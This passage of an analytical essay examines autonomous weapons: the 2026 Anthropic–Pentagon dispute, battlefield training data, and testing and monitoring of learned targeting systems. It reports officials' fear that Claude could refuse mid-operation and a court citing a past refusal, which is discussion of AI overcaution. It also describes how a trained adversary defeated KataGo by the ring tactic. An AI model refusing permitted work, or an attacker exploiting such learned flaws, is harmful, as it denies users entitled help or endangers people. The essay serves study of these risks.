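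The department and Anthropic nevertheless disagreed about such weapons. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded access for all lawful uses, which the company's chief executive refused in February 2026. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He gave no error rates, but said the department had not accepted an offer to work together on improving reliability. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, reports a more specific concern about distribution shift from a source close to the company, who said that the models behave unpredictably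 in novel scenarios, which could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation.

The department's spokesman said the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, defended some autonomy. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he argues that the acceptable level should depend on the risk. His first example is a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. He considers an autonomous counterattack low-risk in that case because it would take place in space. His second is a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and he asks who could oppose that. The first example is fairly persuasive, since few bystanders are in space. The strength of the second depends on what else flies near the base. Neither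 obviously needs a language model, because air defence systems have made similar decisions with written criteria for decades.

Anthropic worried that unreliable software would lead to engagements that should not happen, while Michael worried that it would fail to act. He told Fortune (2026) that he feared "some refusal" in the middle of a fight would put American troops at risk. A model can have both faults, and reducing one may increase the other, just as a higher threshold for firing spares more helicopters but lets through more attackers.

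In a March 2026 memo justifying the exclusion of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no support for this in the government's record. Deployed Claude models are static and do not learn, Anthropic cannot access or alter them, and the department tests each new model before using it. Claude can still perform worse when conditions in a war change. The prohibition on autonomous warfare was purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

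That court ruled mostly for Anthropic in August. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court considered it reasonable to fear a refusal during operations, partly because Claude had once declined to answer researchers at a government agency. The California order describes what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and notes that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users. Neither court had to decide whether Claude could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's decision.

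## Where does the data come from, and what is missing from it?

Weapon developers have to collect their data in tests, simulations or wars, whereas developers of language models can start with text that people have already written. The data weapon developers need depends on the weapon's design.

### What each design needs

A rule-based weapon needs validated target profiles. To validate a profile for a particular radar, engineers need recordings of that radar in all its operating modes, and of the weather and ship radars that the profile should not match. Without the second set, they cannot tell whether the profile is too broad, as the Patriot criteria were.

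The training data can be a fairly small collection. Skydio's network, for example, learned to fly from three hours of logs. Kostopoulos (2019) therefore goes too far in saying that machine learning always requires "big data" in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), which also notes that autonomous functions do not necessarily require machine learning.

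For imitation learning, developers need records of operators' decisions together with the orders, radio messages and intelligence reports the operators had. An army may have all of these but be unable to link them. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) cites a 2020 survey of the US Department of Defense in which only 13% of active-duty personnel said their agency had the systems to label data effectively. Only 11% said data reached the right analysts at least three-quarters of the time. The survey collected opinions rather than measurements, but it suggests that matching a shot to the radio message that prompted it would be hard.

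Reinforcement learning needs a simulator that models civilians and opponents, and military modellers have often left civilians out. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Multi-Dimensional Modeling for Irregular Warfare*, US Army officer Erik Davis describes a wargame about an invasion in the Indo-Pacific. Its organisers deliberately removed the civilian population to concentrate on large-scale combat. Davis also says Army analysts tend to convert human factors into physical ones. For instance, they might represent a large resistance movement by making friendly tank rounds 16% more effective.

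Davis writes about wargames and planning models, not training simulators. But if developers built a simulator on such a model, it would contain no one the policy should spare. As in the simulated dogfights, a penalty for wrongful shots would then have no effect, whatever its size.

Most of the war data that governments now share, however, consists of labelled examples for training perception components.

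### Failures that people can expect but not specify

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for UNIDIR, is the most influential account of what can go wrong with this data. It argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects in use is complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers built and tested it with. War makes these conditions difficult to meet. Smoke may hide half a vehicle, fog may blur it, and the enemy may disguise it. The enemy also changes its vehicles and tactics during the war, so data that was representative in spring may be out of date by autumn.

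Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives examples of errors and deception. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company presented an algorithm that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but in the same demonstration it marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. In a civilian experiment, researchers taped a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph.

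Holland Michel concludes from this that nobody can list beforehand the situations the software will get wrong. A battlefield always contains more variety than any sample of data, so the software will sometimes encounter situations unlike anything its developers saw, and it will get some of them wrong. If the developers had thought of one of these situations, they could have added it to the data or tested for it. If a test shows that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that error. But if the camera mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

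A textbook estimate from statistics, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, shows that it is possible to measure how much is missing without knowing what. Suppose engineers have recorded $N$ objects and sorted them into kinds, and that $f_1$ kinds turned up exactly once. The chance that the next object belongs to a kind they have never seen is then roughly

$$\frac{f_1}{N}.$$

If 50 kinds of object appeared exactly once among 10,000 recorded objects, the chance that the next object is of an unrecorded kind is about 0.5%. A weapon that meets 1,000 objects can therefore expect about five of unfamiliar kinds, but engineers can't tell from this estimate what they will be. The estimate also assumes that the next object comes from the same place and period as the recordings, so the true figure could be much higher in a new war.

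A UNIDIR press release (2021) quotes Holland Michel as saying that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is probably too strong, since people have also failed to foresee accidents with many other complex machines. Autonomous weapons differ from those machines because a recognition error can send a weapon that is otherwise working perfectly at the wrong person.

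It also creates an accountability problem that Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, call a paradox. It may be impossible to hold a commander responsible for a failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated, yet she could have anticipated some harm, because everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail. The paradox seems less severe if the law asks whether she accepted a reasonable overall risk, as it might for a shell that sometimes lands off target. But she can judge the shell's risk from an error rate measured in similar conditions, which she may not have for an autonomous weapon.

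Some of the best evidence since 2021 comes from self-driving cars, which face no enemy and leave better public records than weapons do. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026) published an analysis of their crashes. By far the largest category is crashes possibly caused by false detections, in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist and is hit from behind. The cause of the false detections is unknown, though there is some evidence that shadows contribute, and low sun may too. Even after years of driving on public roads, people still cannot predict when these errors will happen, only that they will.

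The analysis is less convincing on how common the problem is. Its evidence is that other vehicles hitting the car from behind account for 50% of self-driving car crashes, compared with about 30% of crashes with human drivers. But that share could be higher even if self-driving cars are hit from behind no more often. For example, human drivers might have 100 crashes, 30 of them from behind. If the software prevents 40 of the other 70, 30 of the remaining 60 crashes are from behind, which is 50%.

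### From the forest to the desert

Holland Michel's requirement that data in use resemble the data from development means avoiding distribution shift. This shift can happen simply because the weapon is used somewhere new, even without an enemy or a policy whose compounding errors take it into unfamiliar situations.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a targeting model that learned from vehicles in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This is plausible with infrared images, where a vehicle stands out as a warm shape against a cool forest floor. Desert sand at midday can be as hot as the vehicle or hotter, so the contrast the model relied on disappears or reverses. A person would still recognise the vehicle's shape, but the model may not have needed to learn that shape from the forest images.

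Let $f(x)$ be the model's label for an image $x$ and $y$ the correct label. Training reduces the error rate on images from one distribution, $P_{\text{train}}$:

$$\text{err}(P_{\text{train}}) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{train}}}\left[f(x) \neq y\right].$$

The army cares about $\text{err}(P_{\text{use}})$, the error rate where it uses the weapon, but training does not directly reduce this rate. Suppose the model is wrong about 2% of vehicles in forests and 30% of vehicles in deserts, and that 95% of the test images show forests and the rest show deserts. The error rate on the test is then $0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 3.4\%$. In a desert war the rate would be 30%, even though 3.4% is correct for the test images.

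Training on many landscapes helps, but developers can lose the benefit later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on diverse environments but validated only in temperate Europe. Each time its developers adjust it to do better in the European tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical images.

More varied images cannot solve the problem when the same image means something different in a new place. A pickup truck with men in the back usually carries fighters in one war and farm workers in the next, and the pictures may be nearly identical. The developers would need to know how people in each place use pickup trucks, which they cannot learn from pictures of trucks.

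### Ukraine's drone footage

Ukraine has the largest known collection of training data from a modern war, and in 2026 it began sharing it systematically. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the new defence minister, announced the plan in January and, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*, called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries. By March his ministry had built a platform on which companies could train models without direct access to sensitive databases.

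The main platform is now Avengers AI Labs. According to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), it holds more than 5 million annotated frames and sensor data on millions of detected objects such as tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Most of this data comes from DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle. The ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting.

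The British defence ministry is inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. They will work inside a secure system and cannot download the data. Britain is the first foreign partner on this platform but not the first to receive Ukrainian data. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine announced a similar partnership with Germany in April. Private firms also have footage of the war. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of it.

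Russia is doing much the same. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reports that the defence ministry has its own platform for giving drone developers combat data and that more than 40 organisations have joined. Sputnik is a government mouthpiece, so the number is only a claim, but the platform is plausible because Russia has good reason to build one.

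At 25 frames per second, one million hours of video contain 90 billion frames, so 5 million annotated frames would be about one in every 18,000. The annotated frames are less varied than their number suggests. The ministry says they come from tens of thousands of flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each would have contributed 100 frames on average, and many of those may show the same tank from almost the same angle.

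The ministry also says that systems trained on the data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, as Antoniuk reports. This figure is not a measure of accuracy, because it leaves out targets that nobody identified and does not show how many civilian cars the systems marked as military.

The main thing missing from the footage is the true status of the people in it. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, describes videos in which a soldier jumps or a driver swerves to avoid an attacking drone. An annotator who labels a man in uniform "infantry" usually cannot see whether he was a medic, was too badly wounded to fight or was trying to surrender, and hardly anyone can check afterwards at the front. The label is therefore the annotator's opinion, based on the same pixels that the software gets.

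Testing the software against more of these labels would not reveal the annotators' mistakes, just as measuring its agreement with operators does not reveal the operators' mistakes. Ukraine might be able to use other reports stored in DELTA to correct some labels. Public descriptions of the platform mention images and detections, but not later findings about who was hit.

The footage is therefore much more useful for some designs than for others. It is well suited to training software to recognise tanks, because a tank's appearance does not depend on its crew's intentions. For imitation learning, it shows what drone pilots did, but apparently not their orders or what they heard on the radio. For reinforcement learning, footage of the swerving drivers could help engineers build realistic opponents. But a civilian who sees a drone diving at his car will also swerve, and software that learned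 to treat swerving as a sign of an enemy would attack him.

### Engagements that did not take place

An archive that contains only attacks also has selection bias, meaning that the way people collected the examples makes them unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 pickup trucks use a road and 50 of them carry fighters. Drone operators with good informants attack 40 of those 50 and, by mistake, two of the other 950. If the army keeps only footage of attacks, its archive contains 42 pickups, and 40 of them (95%) carried fighters, compared with 5% of all the pickups on the road. Software trained on the archive would learn that a pickup is almost certainly a target.

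The informants caused the difference, but they do not appear in the video. So the better the operators were at choosing targets, the more misleading their archive is for software that lacks the information the operators had.

The obvious remedy is to keep footage of the 958 pickups that nobody attacked. Someone then has to label them without knowing for certain what they carried, because nobody stopped them. Labelling all of them "civilian" would be wrong for the ten that carried fighters and right for about 99%. That error rate is acceptable in this example, but the method would work badly if the operators had held fire mostly because they had run out of drones, since many more of the pickups they left alone could then have carried fighters.

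Ukraine's collection probably suffers less from this bias than an archive of strikes would, because reconnaissance drones film whatever passes below them. Livingstone's list of object types includes only military ones, but it is incomplete, so the platform may also hold labelled tractors and ambulances. Anyone training a weapon on this data would need to find out how many of these it contains and how close to the front the drones filmed them, since few civilians remain there.

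### Data that nobody recorded

Engineers can fill some gaps with synthetic data, which is generated by a computer rather than recorded by a sensor. Deng explains that most methods extract the statistical properties of an original dataset and reproduce them. Others start from knowledge of how something works. For example, someone who knows the physics of dice can simulate throws of a weighted die without ever throwing one.

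Synthetic data is attractive for weapons because rare cases matter a great deal. If one frame in 100,000 shows a person surrendering, 5 million frames contain about 50 examples, which is very few for training a recogniser. A computer can generate 10,000 more, in snow, at dusk and from any angle. The labels are also correct, because the program was set to draw a surrendering soldier. Synthetic data can therefore supply each person's true status, which combat footage lacks, without using images of real civilians.

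Designers who generate training images have to decide what surrender looks like. If they show surrendering soldiers only with both hands raised, the software will learn to spare soldiers in that pose. But a man with a broken arm can raise only one hand, and another may lie face down because he is afraid to stand. No theory predicts how frightened people behave as well as physics predicts how a die falls. Generating another million images from the same assumptions would make the software more confident but no more likely to recognise that the man with the broken arm is surrendering.

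Generating synthetic data by copying the statistics of real footage avoids some of these assumptions but reproduces the gaps in the footage. A program that learned from footage of 50 surrenders can vary the lighting and background, but it has no information about a gesture that none of the 50 people made. Deng says that synthetic data can counterbalance bias and supply data where there are none, but that they are not a "silver bullet". They can counterbalance bias only if the designers already know which way the data are biased. Synthetic data therefore work well for cases that people can name but that are too rare to film. They do little about Holland Michel's unknown cases, because nobody knows to generate them.

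The UK government's August 2026 *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine lists synthetic data and AI assurance among the subjects for joint research. To check whether synthetic recordings resemble real ones, both countries will need real recordings that were not used in training.

### Bias against groups, and whose data it is

Average accuracy can hide errors about groups of people, just as it can hide errors about deserts. If wheelchair users make up one person in 200 in the data, a recogniser could mistake every wheelchair for a weapon mount and still be right about 99.5% of people. Collecting ten times as much data from the same places would leave wheelchair users' share of it unchanged.

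In *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the British charity Privacy International warns that even advanced militaries find it hard to build software that can distinguish a walking cane from a gun, and that training data may contain biases against racialised groups and on the basis of gender. It adds that a system can become biased when its users move it to a new setting. For example, facial recognition built for police work may not suit combat. Nine states, including Austria, Canada, Germany and Mexico, submitted a working paper on bias in autonomous weapons to the expert group in March 2024 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2024).

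Privacy International's main argument is that autonomous weapons depend on huge amounts of personal data for training, testing and use, and that anyone's data could end up in a lethal algorithm without their knowledge. Data protection law often does not help, because it exempts national security and defence. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI contain similar exemptions. The charity wants a binding treaty that limits what data states may use and, in particular, stops them from reusing social media and commercial data for targeting without clear legal safeguards.

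The argument is strongest for weapons that attack people, and much weaker for other weapons. A drone that homes in on radars needs no personal data, and a system that recognises tanks needs hardly any. Privacy International's wartime examples also involve decision support tools, not autonomous weapons. They include Ukraine's use of Clearview AI, which collects facial images from social media, to identify Russian soldiers, and reports that Israeli targeting tools in Gaza draw on Palestinians' social media activity. But they show that armies already use civilian data in war, and a person's face or contacts could fairly easily become part of a target profile.

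The charity's two concerns also conflict. Engineers need more images of wheelchair users to reduce errors about them, so wheelchair users would have to submit to more surveillance to be safer from the software. Privacy International replies in effect that more data often does not improve accuracy, because large datasets also contain more noise and bias. That is true of data collected indiscriminately, but less so of images chosen to fill a known gap. Paying volunteers to be filmed, or generating the images, would avoid most of the conflict.

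No state seems to have published a reply to the briefing. The terms of the Ukrainian platform are a partial answer in practice, since companies get anonymised data that they cannot take off the platform. The ministry says it anonymises and delays the data to protect its soldiers. This leaves open what happens to the image of a civilian who walked through the frame, because a model can learn from the image even if nobody can find out her name. In their declaration, which is not legally binding, Britain and Ukraine promise "trusted safeguards on data" but do not say whom the safeguards protect.

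Privacy International also predicts that military technology will spread to policing and other civilian uses. Britain's first project under the partnership gives this some support, since Antoniuk reports that it will help guard a British defence site against "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". The system turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors and is not a weapon, but it relies on data from a war and will be used partly against civilian protesters in a country at peace.

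## How can such a weapon be tested before use?

Developers cannot list everything their data leaves out, so an army needs other evidence of how a weapon will behave. Engineers can prove statements about the software, run it in simulation, try the weapon in the field and monitor it in service. Such evidence might establish the weapon's reliability or its robustness. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines reliability as performing as required, "without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Most tests measure reliability, but in a war the enemy can change the conditions in which the weapon operates.

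### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can prove that a set of written rules never permits a certain action. A trained network has no rules to read, but it is a mathematical function, so they can try to prove things about it too. In a common type of network, each unit either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. A network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of these two states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. No computer could check them one by one, so verification software has to rule out huge groups of combinations at once.

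In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that neural networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft met specific requirements. Each network had 300 units but only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so the researchers could write the required behaviour as inequalities. They proved, for example, that networks would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was approaching from directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

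A learned decision policy for the base could be small enough for such a proof if the perception component passes it only a few numbers. Engineers might then prove that the policy never fires at an object recorded as friendly. The proof would work whether they had trained the policy on operators' decisions or with rewards, because it concerns the finished network. They would have to redo the proof after any further training.

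The perception component is much harder to verify. A camera image can consist of millions of numbers, and nobody can define a school bus by inequalities. Researchers usually settle for a weaker property, called local robustness:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \implies f(x') = f(x).$$

Here $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ is the label the network gives it, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, the proof covers every version of that image in which no pixel differs by more than two levels, all of which look the same to a person. If the image shows a bus, the proof does not cover the same bus seen from behind or covered in mud. And if the network mislabels the original image as an army truck, the proof guarantees only that it will give the same wrong label to the other versions.

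The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held for the sixth time in 2025, indicates roughly how large a network these tools can handle. Its problems range from controllers with a few hundred units to image classifiers with millions of adjustable numbers. One classifier in the 2022 contest had 138 million, but the properties to be proved allowed changes to only a limited number of pixels. As of 2026, no comparable guarantee seems to exist for a frontier language model. Faster computers alone would not provide one, because someone would also have to express "never attack an ambulance" as a formula about the model's input.

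Explanation methods have a more modest purpose, which is to identify what a network relied on, often by drawing a heat map over the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained values inside networks with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have explained what the networks had learned. Newer methods trace intermediate steps inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied one to an Anthropic model and got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

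These methods are still useful for finding faults. If a heat map highlights the forest floor instead of the vehicle, engineers know they need different images. A map that highlights the vehicle is much weaker evidence that the network works properly, because it covers only one image and the network may still use the wrong feature of the vehicle.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Where proof does not reach, testers run the weapon many times and count the failures. Let $q$ be the probability of a failure in one trial. The chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without any is $(1-q)^n$. If testers see no failures, they can take as their 95% upper bound the value of $q$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

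$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the weapon fails once. Testers also need to count wrongful firings and failures to fire separately, because a weapon that never fires would pass every test for wrongful firing.

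Field trials seldom come near these numbers. The modified F-16 made 21 test flights. Even if all of them had been faultless and the software had stayed the same, the results would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 13% per flight. But the team changed the software during the trials, and strictly speaking each change restarts the count unless engineers can show that it does not affect the behaviour under test.

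A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but they may not be independent. Suppose engineers write 100 scenarios and run each one 300 times with slightly different winds. If the wind hardly matters and the scenario decides whether the weapon fails, the 30,000 runs are only as informative as 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%.

The bound also holds only if the trials resemble use. A simulator that deletes wreckage below 50 metres will report no damage to houses however often it runs. Distribution shift can undermine field trials in the same way. Suppose that 0.5% of the objects a weapon meets in use belong to kinds that no trial included. The trials give no information about these objects, so in the worst case the weapon gets all of them wrong. After 30,000 clean trials the bound on its overall error rate is then

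$$0.995 \times 0.0001 + 0.005 \times 1 \approx 0.0051,$$

or about 1 in 200. Another 30,000 trials with the same objects would barely improve it.

Simulation can reveal different problems depending on the design. With written rules, it reveals combinations of conditions that the writers did not expect, and engineers can trace each bad result to a line in the rules. With imitation, testers should let the trained system act in the simulator, not just compare its choices with recordings, because the car that relied on its brake light would pass that comparison. With reinforcement learning, testers need a second simulator, preferably from another team, because the policy may have learned to exploit mistakes in the first. But if both teams wrongly assumed that frightened drivers slow down, the second simulator will not expose the error.

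Field trials expose the weapon to conditions that the simulator's programmers forgot, such as glare, worn sensors and tired crews. Testers can also check whether the simulator is reliable by running the same few dozen scenarios in both settings and comparing the results. But no army can put unsuspecting civilians in front of an armed weapon. Testers have to disarm it or use dummies and actors, and an actor playing a surrendering soldier may not behave like a real one because he knows he is safe.

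### Why half of the alarms can be false

Suppose 1 in 100 objects over the town is a valid target, and the recogniser correctly classifies 99% of targets and 99% of everything else. Out of 10,000 objects, 100 are targets, and the recogniser flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is another 99, so half of the 198 objects it flags are not targets.

Testers could easily miss this if they used equal numbers of targets and other objects, because 99% of the alarms in their test would be correct with the same software. For nine alarms in ten to be correct over the town, the recogniser would have to correctly classify 99.89% of the objects that are not targets.

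A second look helps less than it would if its errors were independent of the first look's, because it usually uses the same camera and network. A gull that resembled a drone at the first look will probably still resemble one a second later. With independent errors, only about one in 10,000 objects that are not drones would be flagged both times, and 99% of double alarms would be correct. A different kind of sensor would help more, to the extent that it does not also mistake gulls for drones.

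A commander can also change the proportion of attackers among the objects the weapon detects by choosing where to use it. If half of the objects approaching a ship across open water are attackers, 99% of the alarms are correct with the same recogniser. An error rate from a test therefore means little unless we also know what else will be in front of the sensors.

### An opponent who looks for the failure

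Random trials estimate how often a weapon fails on average, but they can miss rare failures that an enemy could exploit. Suppose the software fails in one situation in a million. In 30,000 random trials, testers have about a 3% chance of seeing that failure even once. An enemy who discovers the situation and is able to recreate it can cause the failure in nearly every attack.

The best-known demonstration comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human and learned mainly by self-play, the method behind some of the air combat software. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how a second program was trained purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. It led KataGo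 to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not treat as in danger until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who worked on the research, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself without learning to avoid this. Self-play opponents are strong and rarely reach the odd positions that the adversary was searching for.

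The flaw was hard to remove even after it was known. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, which KataGo's developers had already done; repeated rounds of attack and retraining; and a different type of network. The defences helped against known attacks, but new adversaries trained against the defended programs won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively. Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the ring.

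Other learned weapons would not necessarily lose this way. The adversary could play as many games as it needed against an exact copy, while an enemy in the field normally gets few attempts and cannot control the whole scene. Still, the drone that Ukrainian investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia contained unencrypted data, and an enemy who extracts a working network can experiment on it at leisure. Any flaw in the network is also shared by every weapon that uses it, whereas two human crews would probably not make an identical mistake.

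An army can test its weapon by training an adversary, a program that learns to defeat it, before anyone else does. If the adversary wins, the army has found a flaw, but if it loses, either the weapon is robust or the training may have stopped too early. An enemy who knows a written rule can also try to exploit it by keeping his behaviour within its limits, but engineers can then read which rule he used and predict what changing it will do.

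### Monitoring weapons in service

Some faults will get past every test, so armies also need to watch how weapons behave in use. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, a US Navy project, point out that accuracy on live data cannot be measured directly, because nobody supplies the correct answers. They instead monitored signs that the data was unfamiliar to the system.

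One research team eventually wants to use its framework for tracking on aircraft carrier decks, but tested it on pictures of digits. The team trained a small network to classify digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. This classifier was 100% accurate on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees and 22% accurate at 90 to 120 degrees. Separate networks, trained to reproduce the same images, made larger errors as new images became less like the training images. Software can measure this error without knowing which digit is in the picture, so it can raise an alarm while the classifier keeps giving answers.

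At the base, an alarm that detects unfamiliar images could make the system hold fire and call an operator. But it may miss some of the worst mistakes, which involve familiar images, such as a pickup truck full of farm workers.

Goodman's team also let the classifier retrain itself on incoming data. This extended its useful range considerably when the rotation changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. The designers could require a person to approve each new version or switch that requirement off. If it were switched off in a weapon, the software would in effect be learning after deployment, and test results from the original version would no longer apply to the version in use.

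Monitoring also depends on evidence that survives. A defence system at a base can keep its recordings, but a loitering weapon destroys itself when it strikes. Unless it transmits its data first, someone has to examine the place it hit, which may be behind enemy lines.

### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on testing is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2012 directive revised in January 2023. Trump's order of 5 June 2026 called for an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. The department had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

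Under that text, testers must show that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. Weapons must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or get further input from an operator. Their design must also keep the probability and consequences of failure low.

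If a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must retest it to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still operates as intended. A weapon that learned continuously would need continuous retesting, so in practice this requirement favours software frozen before release.

In addition to the ordinary weapons review, autonomous weapons covered by the directive need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals for an "urgent military need", and a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

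The requirement about adaptive adversaries is a good response to results like the one in Go. But the directive does not state an acceptable error rate or a number of trials, so two programmes could meet it with very different amounts of evidence. The duty to stop helps only when the weapon can detect that something is wrong. In the Tornado case, the Patriot software identified the aircraft as a missile and detected no problem. Trump's order may fill some of the gaps, because it also called for standardised testing methods within 120 days, though parts of them may stay classified.

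### Is staged testing enough?

The military case relies on testing in stages and restricting use, not on testing every possible situation. Armed forces can start in simulation, move to a range and then to exercises, and have a crew approve every shot until they have some trust in the weapon. They can also use it only where little can go wrong, which reduces the variety of situations that the trials must cover and the share of false alarms.

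For the base beside the town, this could work quite well. Suppose 200 objects pass on an average night, and for 150 nights the software records what it would have done while the crew makes the actual decisions. That would provide 30,000 trials without any risk to a helicopter. The trials would not be fully independent, since many would involve the same gulls and the same evening mail plane, and there might be few attacks among them. But unlike simulated trials, they would come from the airspace where the weapon will operate.

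Waiting is dangerous too, because soldiers die when a defence arrives late. In a September 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment, much of which does not select targets by itself, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must issue interim or conditional approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. They must also use test results from other parts of the government, and they may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

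Reusing test results makes sense for a feature such as a launcher's electrical safety. It is riskier for a recogniser that passed its tests at a desert base and then moves to a town, even if the threat is the same drone. The exception for material changes is also hard to apply to learned software. Engineers can trace what an edited rule affects, but after retraining a network they may not know whether the change was material until they retest it.

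Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that current certification procedures were designed for conventional weapons and leave it largely unclear what to measure in AI or what standards it should meet. They also expect weapons to perform differently in combat than in exercises, and worry that the software's behaviour may drift in service without operators noticing. Their argument is strongest against weapons that are put to new uses. A commander may start with a narrow use and widen it as the war changes, and results from the narrow use may not hold for the wider one.

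The Pentagon plans to address the gap between exercises and combat by using combat as a test. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth said the Pentagon would use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to identify which autonomous systems to expand rapidly. In October, the two men leading the initiative promised to choose which systems to expand based on competitions, exercises and combat performance, and not to declare systems ready "on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

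Combat is a realistic test, but it gives poor estimates of error rates. An army can often count the vehicles it destroyed, but it learns about a wrongful strike only if someone investigates. A weapon that hits many targets and some bystanders may therefore look better than a more selective one. Testing in combat also puts people at risk without their consent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that the need for realistic tests may even tempt governments to seek out conflicts.

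Who runs the tests also matters. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that one task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Putting testers close to users should speed up corrections, a weakness with Patriot, whose test findings never reached operator training. But the same organisation would hold the evidence against a weapon and have a reason to field it.

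Staged testing relies on monitoring after deployment to catch what the tests missed, but that monitoring is not assured either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

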